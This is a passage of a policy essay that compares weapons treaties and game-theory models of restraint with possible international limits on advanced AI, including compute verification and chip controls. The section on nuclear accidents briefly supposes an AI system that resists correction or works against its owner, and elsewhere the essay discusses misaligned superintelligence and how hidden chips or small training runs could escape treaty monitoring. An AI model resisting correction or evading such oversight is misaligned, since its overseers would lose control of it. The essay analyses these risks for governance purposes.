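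The best evidence that the laser protocol caused restraint is the Pentagon's sudden cancellation of the LCMS rifle laser. But that was only one program in one country, the Pentagon cancelled it before delegates adopted the protocol, and few armies seem to have wanted the weapon much.

The Outer Space Treaty ranks lower because no known decision depended on it, and American officials had rejected orbital bombs before any ban existed. Russia's reported nuclear anti-satellite weapon may be the treaty's first real test.

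The Seabed Treaty has the least evidence of having caused restraint. Submarines did the same job better than seabed weapons, and no government is known to have canceled such a weapon because of the treaty.

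## Is restraint harder to keep when the technology obeys its owner?

A country that gives up a weapon it could control loses something useful, and a rival that secretly keeps the weapon gains an advantage. If the weapon might escape control and harm everyone, each country has its own reason not to build it, regardless of any treaty. Restraint should therefore be harder to keep when owners can control the technology. Simple game theory supports this expectation, with an important condition, but the history of biological weapons supports it much less.

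### A weapon both sides can control

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to build a new weapon. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and state A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both build and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

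Real rivals face the choice repeatedly, so they can punish cheating. Suppose that both promise restraint, and that if either catches the other cheating, both build from then on. Whether this threat works depends on how much the states care about the future. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. If *w* is 0.5, a benefit counts half as much with each period of delay, and the two options are worth the same:

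Restraint: 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6

Cheating: 4 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 6

Restraint is worth more than cheating to a government that gives enough weight to the future. Even a fairly short-sighted government will keep the agreement if its rival catches cheating after one period.

If the cheating stays hidden for three periods, the cheater collects 4 three times before the punishment begins. Restraint is then the better choice only if *w*³ is at least 0.5, so *w* must be at least about 0.79. If the cheating stays hidden for ten periods, *w* must be at least about 0.93. A leader who expects to lose power soon, or who fears a war next year, may not value the future that highly. In this game only the threat of discovery keeps a state from building, so the agreement can be no more reliable than its verification.

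### Adding a risk of disaster

Now suppose building the weapon also brings a chance *p* of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 10, and that this chance is the same whether one state builds or both do. Building against a restrained rival is then worth 4 − 10*p* on average, which is less than the 3 from restraint once *p* exceeds 0.1.

At *p* = 0.2, a lone builder expects only 2, so each state prefers to restrain as long as the other does. But if the rival builds, restraint no longer prevents the disaster. The state then builds too, because it expects 0 from building and −1 from holding back. Each side therefore still needs some confidence that the other will restrain, though much less than certainty. With these payoffs, a state does at least as well by restraining if the probability that its rival restrains is at least 1 / (10*p*), which is 50 percent at *p* = 0.2 and 20 percent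 at *p* = 0.5.

This version of the game is a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, has the same structure. In its example, each state gets 10 if both restrain and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should restrain if it sees even an 11 percent chance that its rival is doing so. The paper concludes that even verification that is "far from perfect" could make cooperation possible.

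However, a risk restrains a state only if the state believes in it. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and B puts it at 5 percent. B expects 3.5 from building alone, which is more than 3, so it builds. A can foresee this, so it builds too, even though it thinks disaster is fairly likely. A treaty that relies on fear can therefore fail if just one government thinks the risk is low.

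A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence may still build one. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of fatally losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A Chinese superintelligence would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which the American government considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds one, because it prefers a 10 percent risk to a 20 percent risk.

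Inspections could change that decision by lowering the 20 percent to below 10. But if the United States were certain it could control the system, it would see no risk in building, so any remaining chance of a secret Chinese project would be a reason to build. No realistic inspection could remove that chance entirely. This is the clearest way that obedience makes restraint harder, although the example leaves out other risks of building, such as provoking a war.

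### Nixon renounces germ weapons

Biological weapons offer the best historical test, because governments feared that nobody could control them. Germs multiply, and a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare, warning of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences." The United States gave up the right to use germs even in retaliation, limited its research to defense and destroyed its stocks without waiting for a treaty.

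The United States had other motives besides fear. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and officials doubted that germs, which act slowly and depend on the weather, had much military value. Cheap biological weapons would also have given poorer countries a way to threaten a nuclear power. In terms of the game, a country that built the weapons alone would have gained little compared with mutual restraint, so even a small risk of disaster could have been enough to favor restraint.

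The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty has no inspectors, so a party that suspects a violation can only consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The American government accepted these weak terms partly because it thought a country would gain little by cheating.

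### Why the Soviet Union built more

The Soviet government signed the convention but secretly expanded its own program. It employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that made drugs and vaccines. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and more resistant to treatment.

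Soviet leaders had plenty of evidence that germs could escape. In 1937 the deputy director of a military laboratory infected himself with plague without knowing it and traveled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died. The authorities moved the institute to an island in a lake and let the work continue. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat and kept the program going.

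Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how the Soviet military might have managed the danger of contagion. Smallpox and plague suited an attack on North America because an ocean separated it from the Soviet Union, and they could sicken the survivors of a nuclear war there. China shared a long border with the Soviet Union, so he reasons that planners would have preferred to attack it with an agent such as Marburg virus, which kills most of its victims but spreads much less easily. The program did learn to mass-produce Marburg virus. The Soviet population was also almost fully vaccinated against smallpox. An expert who considered these weapons uncontrollable would have objected that the precautions might fail, but a military that trusted the precautions could consider *p* acceptably low.

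Some Soviet defense ministry officials opposed biological weapons, arguing that the program was ineffective and that the growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. But Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, wanted money for modern genetics and knew that the military could provide it. He reportedly said that party leaders would never fund ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be invented, but Zilinskas reports that former weapons scientists widely considered Ovchinnikov the most influential supporter of the new program. A game-theory model with two states as the only players leaves out people inside a government who may gain from a weapon that makes the country no safer.

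Distrust also played a part. Foreign journalists watched the Americans destroy their biological weapons, but when Soviet officials toured a former weapons site in 1972, the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet scientists that the American program had continued in secret. The United States had encouraged this belief with a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied a hidden weapons program, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg. The book calls this "a horrendous mistake." Senior Soviet intelligence officials probably knew the truth, so distrust may have been more useful for winning arguments in Moscow than decisive in itself.

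Zilinskas thinks the likelihood of keeping the program secret also contributed to the decision. American intelligence on the program was poor throughout the 1970s, and the first defector from it did not reach the West until 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. In the repeated game, cheating that stays hidden for 17 years leaves a government better off unless it values each year at least 0.96 times as much as the year before.

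The punishment in the game never came either. After the defector's revelations, the United States and Britain protested privately and pressed for access to Soviet sites, but neither resumed making biological weapons. The United States had called the weapons uncontrollable and useless, so it could hardly threaten to build them again. Fear of a weapon can therefore weaken a treaty as well as support it, because the side that fears the weapon gives up the threat to build it in response.

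President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet violation in 1992 and ordered an end to the program. That September Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories, but it did not keep the promise. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has returned to claiming that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

Fear of uncontrollable effects did not secure Soviet compliance, but it did contribute to a major American decision to disarm that did not depend on verification. Because the treaty had no inspectors, the Soviet violation cannot show whether an inspected treaty on the same weapons would have failed. Still, the record is evidence against the idea that fear of a technology is enough to ensure restraint.

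### The inspection system that never arrived

Governments began negotiating a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, allowed visits to those sites, and provided for investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheaters and would expose defensive research and company secrets.

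The objection had some merit. A laboratory can grow a large amount of bacteria from a single vial, using equipment that also makes vaccines, so inspectors can't look for a set quantity of material, as they can with 8 kg of plutonium. But the rejection left the treaty with no inspections, and the talks collapsed.

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they created a working group that decides by consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over that decision, said it broke a "21-year-old deadlock" (CBW Events, 2026). By August 2026 the group had formally agreed on about 90 percent of its draft report, but the remaining text included the hardest questions. The United States raised concerns about the term "legally-binding" in the part on verification, and Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the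 work in recent sessions. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) gives a day-by-day account.

Governments also disagreed about whether exporters may refuse to sell biological materials and equipment, and only five negotiating days remained, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists those days as 7 to 11 December 2026. The group reports to a review conference in 2027. Even if it succeeds, it will have agreed only on further steps, and inspections would not start soon.

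CBW Events gives the convention major credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. That may be right, but most governments had little use for such weapons, so it is unclear, as with the other treaties, how much of the restraint the convention caused.

### Rain as a weapon

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnamese supply routes to mud. Press reports and a Senate inquiry made the flights public. The seeding raised the prospect of armies trying to steer storms or set off earthquakes, with effects nobody could confine to the enemy. In August 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a ban, and the Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977.

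The treaty forbids parties to manipulate natural processes as a weapon against one another if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe." The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometers and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season. Smaller uses, such as clearing fog from an airfield, remain legal. The treaty has no inspectors. A party can complain to the Security Council or ask for a committee of experts to establish the facts, but no party has ever formally accused another of a violation.

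The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention is weak evidence that treaties can restrain weapons with uncontrollable effects, because the American and Soviet governments gave up a weapon that hardly existed, as they had in the Seabed Treaty. Nobody has shown that an army can direct a hurricane or trigger an earthquake on demand, and the military benefit of the American rainmaking flights during the Vietnam War was never clear. Iraq set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, but this did not clearly test the convention, since Iraq had signed it without ratifying it and burning oil is arguably not the manipulation of a natural process. Fewer than 80 states have joined.

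### Nuclear weapons were never fully under control

A nuclear warhead has no aims, but the people and machines around it can fail. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A later government review found that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. In 1966, another American bomber crashed near Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its bombs went off, scattering plutonium over the countryside.

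Warning systems failed too. In November 1979 a training program loaded into American warning computers made them display a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that it was a false alarm because a real attack would have involved many more missiles.

Governments also worried that someone might fire a weapon without permission. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers harassed a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo, and no coded lock prevented its officers from firing it. By one account, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer talked him out of it. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because allied troops could have seized the weapons.

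These failures make it harder to separate controllable technologies from uncontrollable ones. Both superpowers knew that their control was imperfect and that a nuclear disaster was always possible, yet they built tens of thousands of warheads. They may have judged the risk low enough to accept, or thought that disarming alone was worse, as A does in the game when B builds.

Owners' control over their weapons did make some agreements easier. In December 1962 a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the American locks on nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications link. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other at once about any accident or unauthorized launch that could cause a nuclear war. Neither side gained from the other's accidents, so neither had much reason to cheat.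 Rivals who cannot agree to give up a technology may still be able to agree on how to prevent its accidental use.

A faulty warning system is still very different from an AI system that works against its owner. Petrov's satellite had no goals, and he was able to ignore it. Nuclear history therefore shows how governments deal with errors and accidents, but not how they would deal with a technology that resists correction.

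### How many violations can a treaty survive?

The NPT has survived even though several countries outside it have nuclear weapons. Each new nuclear power made nuclear war somewhat more likely, but the others could deter it from attacking, and the treaty still limited further spread. A treaty against uncontrollable AI might not survive even one violator, because a single system could harm every country, including those that complied.

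Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* on this difference. They think humanity could probably survive AI misuse and AI-driven wars, terrible as these might be, but not a misaligned superintelligence. A halt would therefore have to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

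Zero tolerance is a very demanding standard. Suppose 190 states join a treaty and each has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking it. The chance that none does is:

0.99^190 ≈ 0.15

The treaty would then have an 85 percent chance of at least one violation. If only ten of the members could build the forbidden technology, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. This is one reason to limit how many actors have the means to build such a system. A violation need not be fatal if other governments discover it and stop the project in time, so the speed of detection matters as much as the number of potential violators.

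Whether an AI is obedient or uncontrollable may matter less than this suggests, because a state with a powerful enough system, even an obedient one, could be intolerable to its rivals. Katzke and Futerman consider a superintelligence that could disable another country's nuclear forces. The country that lost its ability to retaliate would be at the owner's mercy, even if the system followed every order. Its government might therefore attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict.

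A decisive weapon also undermines the repeated game, because the threat to build in return works only if the cheated state can still carry it out. Once a violator can disarm everyone else, it is too late to respond, so monitors have to catch the project before it is finished.

Katzke and Futerman argue that both sides should prefer mutual restraint, because a race could end in war even if the AI obeyed, and because whoever commanded a superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions as well as its enemies. The risk of war is a persuasive reason. The risk to domestic institutions is less persuasive, since a leader who expected to command the system personally might welcome the destruction of checks and balances.

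Their argument also depends on AI giving a violator a sudden, overwhelming military advantage. They acknowledge that if AI improved armed forces more gradually, rivals could develop their own systems and keep a rough balance. A violation would then be more like another country acquiring nuclear weapons, which is dangerous but leaves other governments time to respond. How many violations a treaty on obedient AI could survive therefore depends on how large an advantage the violator would gain, and how quickly.

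## How far does AI resemble the technologies these treaties covered?

An inspector would learn much less from walking through a data center than from checking a plutonium stockpile. An IAEA inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium missing may have discovered a bomb program, but AI chips look the same whether they are running a chatbot for customers or training a model for an army. Such differences affect what governments can check and what secrets they reveal by allowing inspections.

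### Two scales for dual-use technology

Nearly every weapon has a related civilian technology, so dual use alone can't explain why governments have limited some technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the pattern with two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship has heavy guns and armor, so it is easy to tell from a freighter. Cheating is easier when the military and civilian versions look alike or come from the same factories, or when an owner can quickly convert one into the other.

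Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Nuclear technology ranks low because it is expensive and has only a few important uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks. Drones rank high, and an inspector at a commercial drone factory could learn how many military drones the country could build in a war.

Governments can often cope when a technology rates badly on only one scale. With nuclear technology, governments could not tell a bomb program from an energy program without going inside the plants, but they could admit inspectors without revealing much else. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor technology, but they raised no concern about exposing their armed forces. They also saw that inspections would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

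Arms control is most difficult when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Governments then need intrusive inspections to catch cheating, but those inspections also expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone." They rated 24 technologies, including those covered by four of the five treaties, and discussed AI separately.

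| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Military use | Civilian use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and orbital weapons, 1957–1970 | Yes | Narrow | Narrow | Outer Space Treaty, no inspection in orbit |
| Nuclear technology | No | Narrow | Narrow | NPT, with inspections |
| Chemical technology | No | Narrow | Wide | Chemical Weapons Convention, with inspections |
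| Lasers | Yes | Wide | Wide | Laser protocol, no inspections |
| Satellites and orbital weapons, since 1970 | No | Wide | Wide | Talks, but no new treaty |
| AI | No | Increasingly wide | Increasingly wide | Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail |

Seabed weapons would probably belong in the same category as the early satellites, because a nuclear launch site on the ocean floor has no civilian counterpart and only one use. The rating for lasers is less helpful because the protocol's hard cases involve telling one kind of military laser from another.

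Satellites moved to a different place in the table as the technology developed. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures from inspections could "create an unacceptable risk," as Vaynman and Volpe recount.

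Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space launchers over time. A proposed missile freeze failed in the 1960s partly because Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. The United States could then tell them apart from a distance, and it stopped demanding inspections. Engineers and armed forces can therefore make weapons easier to tell apart from similar technology, even if they do it for other reasons.

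Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because any sign of a system's purpose would be hidden in its code, and governments would refuse to show code that might reveal how their other weapons and products work. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at a data center would also find no physical trace in the hardware that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation.

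Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable," a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Only five technologies fell into the dead zone. One of them, biotechnology, was covered by a treaty, though without verification, and another was motor vehicles, which few governments are likely to have wanted to ban. Their data also exclude components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. AI arguably belongs with these exclusions, so their prediction goes beyond the cases they tested.

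The prediction also assumes that a treaty must separate military AI from civilian AI. A limit on every training run above a certain size would not have to, so it would be easier to check than a military ban. It would also be more expensive to accept, because it would stop profitable civilian work. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that commercial competition would keep driving AI forward even if armed forces agreed to hold back.

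### Where AI differs from the older weapons

Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and the bomb is still the most important use of splitting the atom. AI has uses in almost every industry, and *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, concludes that it is not a weapon. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that a country can run light-water reactors while promising not to enrich uranium, but that AI has no separate peaceful mode. A system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

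The Chemical Weapons Convention partly answers this objection. Like AI, the solvent thiodiglycol has no separate peaceful version, and negotiators could define forbidden uses of AI by their purpose, as the treaty's general-purpose criterion does for chemicals. Checking compliance would be harder for AI, because a stockpile of nerve agent is evidence of a forbidden purpose, while someone can use AI to design a poison without a suspicious quantity of anything.

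Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. A trained model of one terabyte would fit on a portable drive and cross a one-gigabit internet connection in a little over two hours. Nuclear-style accounting detects theft by finding that material is missing, so it would not detect the copying of a model, which leaves the original in place. Governments could respond by limiting training, since a model that is never trained cannot be stolen, and by controlling the chips needed to run copies. Neither measure would recall a model that a company had already published for download.

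Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of company heads to release AI models that could eventually harm millions of people. Private ownership does not legally prevent regulation, because governments already require chemical companies to report their production and admit inspectors. The bigger difference is in the companies' interests, because a limit on advanced AI, unlike the ban on chemical weapons, would restrict the product the companies sell.

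AI's military value is another reason to expect resistance. Unlike blinding lasers, AI already has many uses in armed forces, including intelligence, logistics and autonomous weapons. A treaty is still possible, since most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons despite their value. But the NPT let the five recognized nuclear powers keep theirs, and the countries that lead in AI might insist on a similar exception.

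Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI's value rises gradually with performance. AI rules therefore have no natural dividing line like a first nuclear test. But a country that cheated a little would gain only a little, so its rivals might tolerate some uncertainty about its compliance. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead.

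AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a "dramatic" acceleration in its safety policy as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. In November 2026 the company said it might meet this definition imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read an outside investigation of the company as showing that it already had. By contrast, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 22 years to make their first change to its schedules of controlled chemicals.

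A treaty can allow for technological change by setting a general rule and leaving the numerical limits to a technical body. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general rule covered Novichok agents before its schedules of specific chemicals did. But a technical body for AI would have to revise its limits far more often, and governments would have to trust it with decisions worth a great deal of money.

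### Are chips the new plutonium?

People who want a nuclear-style system for AI usually propose controlling advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips and nuclear material are both dual-use, expensive to produce, countable and made through a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia dominates chip design, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips. TSMC in turn depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. An international body could in principle register each chip at the factory and track it to a data center.

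Large data centers are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it averages 40 percent of that, the number of chips needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days is:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 29,000

With cooling and other equipment, these chips would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly the power used by 30,000 American homes. Satellites could spot the building and its power supply.

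However, inspectors could not see what the chips were computing. Like a centrifuge, a chip makes the dangerous product, whereas plutonium is the product itself. But a chip can be converted to a different use much faster than a centrifuge can. A data center with well-connected chips can switch from serving customers to training a model within hours, without changing its hardware.

Even a count of AI chips would miss some. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and expect Chinese companies to develop their own versions in time. If that happens, the existing suppliers could no longer follow nuclear exporters in making inspection a condition of sale.

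Several proposals would reveal what the chips are computing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* discusses building controls into the chips that would report forbidden computations and ideally block them too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system modeled on the chemical weapons inspectorate. It would combine reports from chips with cloud companies' customer records, audits of large data centers and challenge inspections. Challenge inspections look weak, since no government is known to have requested one under the chemical treaty.

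Auditors could also check how companies divide their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64 percent for research into stronger models and 19 percent for serving customers. An auditor could verify the total fairly easily. To verify the division, the auditor would have to understand what the researchers were doing, which is what the company most wants to keep secret.

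### Proving that nothing is hidden

A treaty on large training runs would require evidence that no undeclared run was taking place. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this with the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive inspection.

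Suppose a treaty covers one million chips, each as powerful as an H100, and inspectors can account for 98 percent of them. The 20,000 missing chips could be broken, badly recorded or smuggled. If they all work, together they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 145 days. Inspectors at a large reprocessing plant face the same difficulty with plutonium.

Daley argues that solving one verification problem in AI can worsen another. Better AI-based analysis would let inspectors catch more violations from the same records, but also infer more secrets. The host would then restrict access, and opponents of the treaty at home could use the remaining doubt to demand more inspection. The researcher Mauricio Baker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more hopeful and thinks that, with certain preparations, verification would be no harder than what governments managed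 in nuclear arms control.

Baker's view is plausible for counting chips and inspecting known data centers, which resemble work inspectors already do. Daley's warning is more persuasive for checking what the chips compute. Chips that can prove how they were used without revealing the details would ease the conflict, but governments would have to trust the design of both the chips and the proof.

Daley considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out. Each would get warning of the other's progress. Even this bargain requires a shared interest, because a country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to give its rival notice.

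### Smaller training runs

Limits on computing power weaken as training methods improve. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed the models took more, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers.

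A run of that size would need only about 2,900 H100 chips for 100 days and 4 megawatts of power, so it would be much easier to hide. The 20,000 missing chips in the earlier example could finish it in about two weeks. A lower threshold would also bring more data centers under inspection, and it would not stay low enough for long. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

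backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. The post singles out Plan A, a proposal that would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit them was under watch. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, answered that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. Nesov guessed that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 would still need about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. A third user thought secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. These are informed guesses, but the third user's conclusion follows if Anthropic's figures are typical.

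Efficiency gains may help small projects less than large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A secret project limited to small runs would miss much of the benefit. But if dangerous models need only 10^25 operations, a secret project able to train one would already be large enough to benefit.

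How much these efficiency gains weaken a treaty depends on its purpose. If the treaty is meant to keep anyone from building a model above some level of danger, every gain puts such a model within reach of more countries and companies. Better methods matter less to a treaty meant to keep two rivals roughly balanced, as long as both have them. A country that cheated with a small cluster might still be no stronger than a rival that obeyed the rules with a large one.

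Governments could also limit models' measured performance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but saw drawbacks in using loss. Loss reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses, but it does not reflect the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors also could not measure loss without access to the model.

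### What is the nuclear analogy good for?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many make comparisons that don't require the technologies to be closely alike. Some borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Others look for mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that a leading AI developer could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work. The Baruch Plan shows that governments once seriously discussed ideas as radical as international ownership of a whole industry.

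The finding is convincing within limits, since a failed plan can be instructive whether or not a chip resembles plutonium. But Hatz selected works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so the review was likely to find people who consider the comparison useful. The review also does not test whether their recommendations were good.

Gibbons accepts that the nuclear analogy draws attention to the danger of giving one person too much power, but argues that it is misdirecting AI policy. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Nuclear history can make racing seem as natural as international control, which complicates Hatz's point about widening the range of policies people consider.

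Horowitz and Kahn object mainly to copying nuclear institutions. They describe the nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. In their view, any work on an IAEA for AI takes effort away from practical standards, and they prefer models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Standards bodies suit problems that everyone wants solved, such as preventing plane crashes, but they are less suited to military rivalry, where one side may gain from breaking the rules.

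Hatz's defense and this criticism are compatible, because nuclear history can help people think about AI rivalry even if an AI agency modeled on the IAEA would fail. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a Finnish briefing paper, takes a similar middle position, arguing that the nuclear arms race is a warning about how competition spreads unsafe technology.

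### Which treaty fits which AI rule?

AI is too broad for one precedent. The best match depends on what a rule would restrict, and each match has a weakness.

| Kind of AI rule | Closest treaty | Main weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Limit which countries may have the largest chip clusters | NPT | Chips do not show what they compute, and models can be copied |
| Make companies declare large training runs and admit inspectors | Chemical Weapons Convention | The rule restricts what the companies sell, and its threshold must keep falling |
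| Ban AI systems designed for a particularly cruel use | Laser protocol | A general model can do harm that nobody designed it for |
| Forbid AI to launch nuclear weapons on its own | Outer Space Treaty | Radar can track a satellite, but outsiders cannot see software in a command system |
| Keep large AI data centers out of international waters | Seabed Treaty | Few owners may want to put them there |

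The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful model for rules on AI developers, because it covers private companies and products with many legitimate uses. The NPT is a better guide to controlling the supply of chips. Its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states would be harder to defend in an AI treaty, since countries that agreed not to build large computing clusters would give up economic growth as well as a weapon.

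Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what governments do with AI, instead of what they possess, when inspectors cannot check it. The laser protocol comes closest to this approach, since its ban on use does not depend on inspecting factories. Under a similar rule for AI, other governments would need to observe only the effects of an attack, so nobody would have to reveal code. But they could respond only after the damage was done, which may be acceptable for a small attack but not for one that disables a country's defenses. It can also be hard to tell whether AI was involved, since a bomb crater does not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

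## Which AI rules have been built on these models, and how have they fared?

Governments have not agreed on a binding treaty that limits military AI or the most powerful AI systems. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, but it does not cover national defense. Researchers, campaigners and some governments have proposed stricter rules to address each of the fears behind the older treaties, but most have not gone beyond the proposal stage. The proposal modeled on the laser ban has reached formal diplomatic talks, where the American and Russian governments resisted it in November 2026.

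### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

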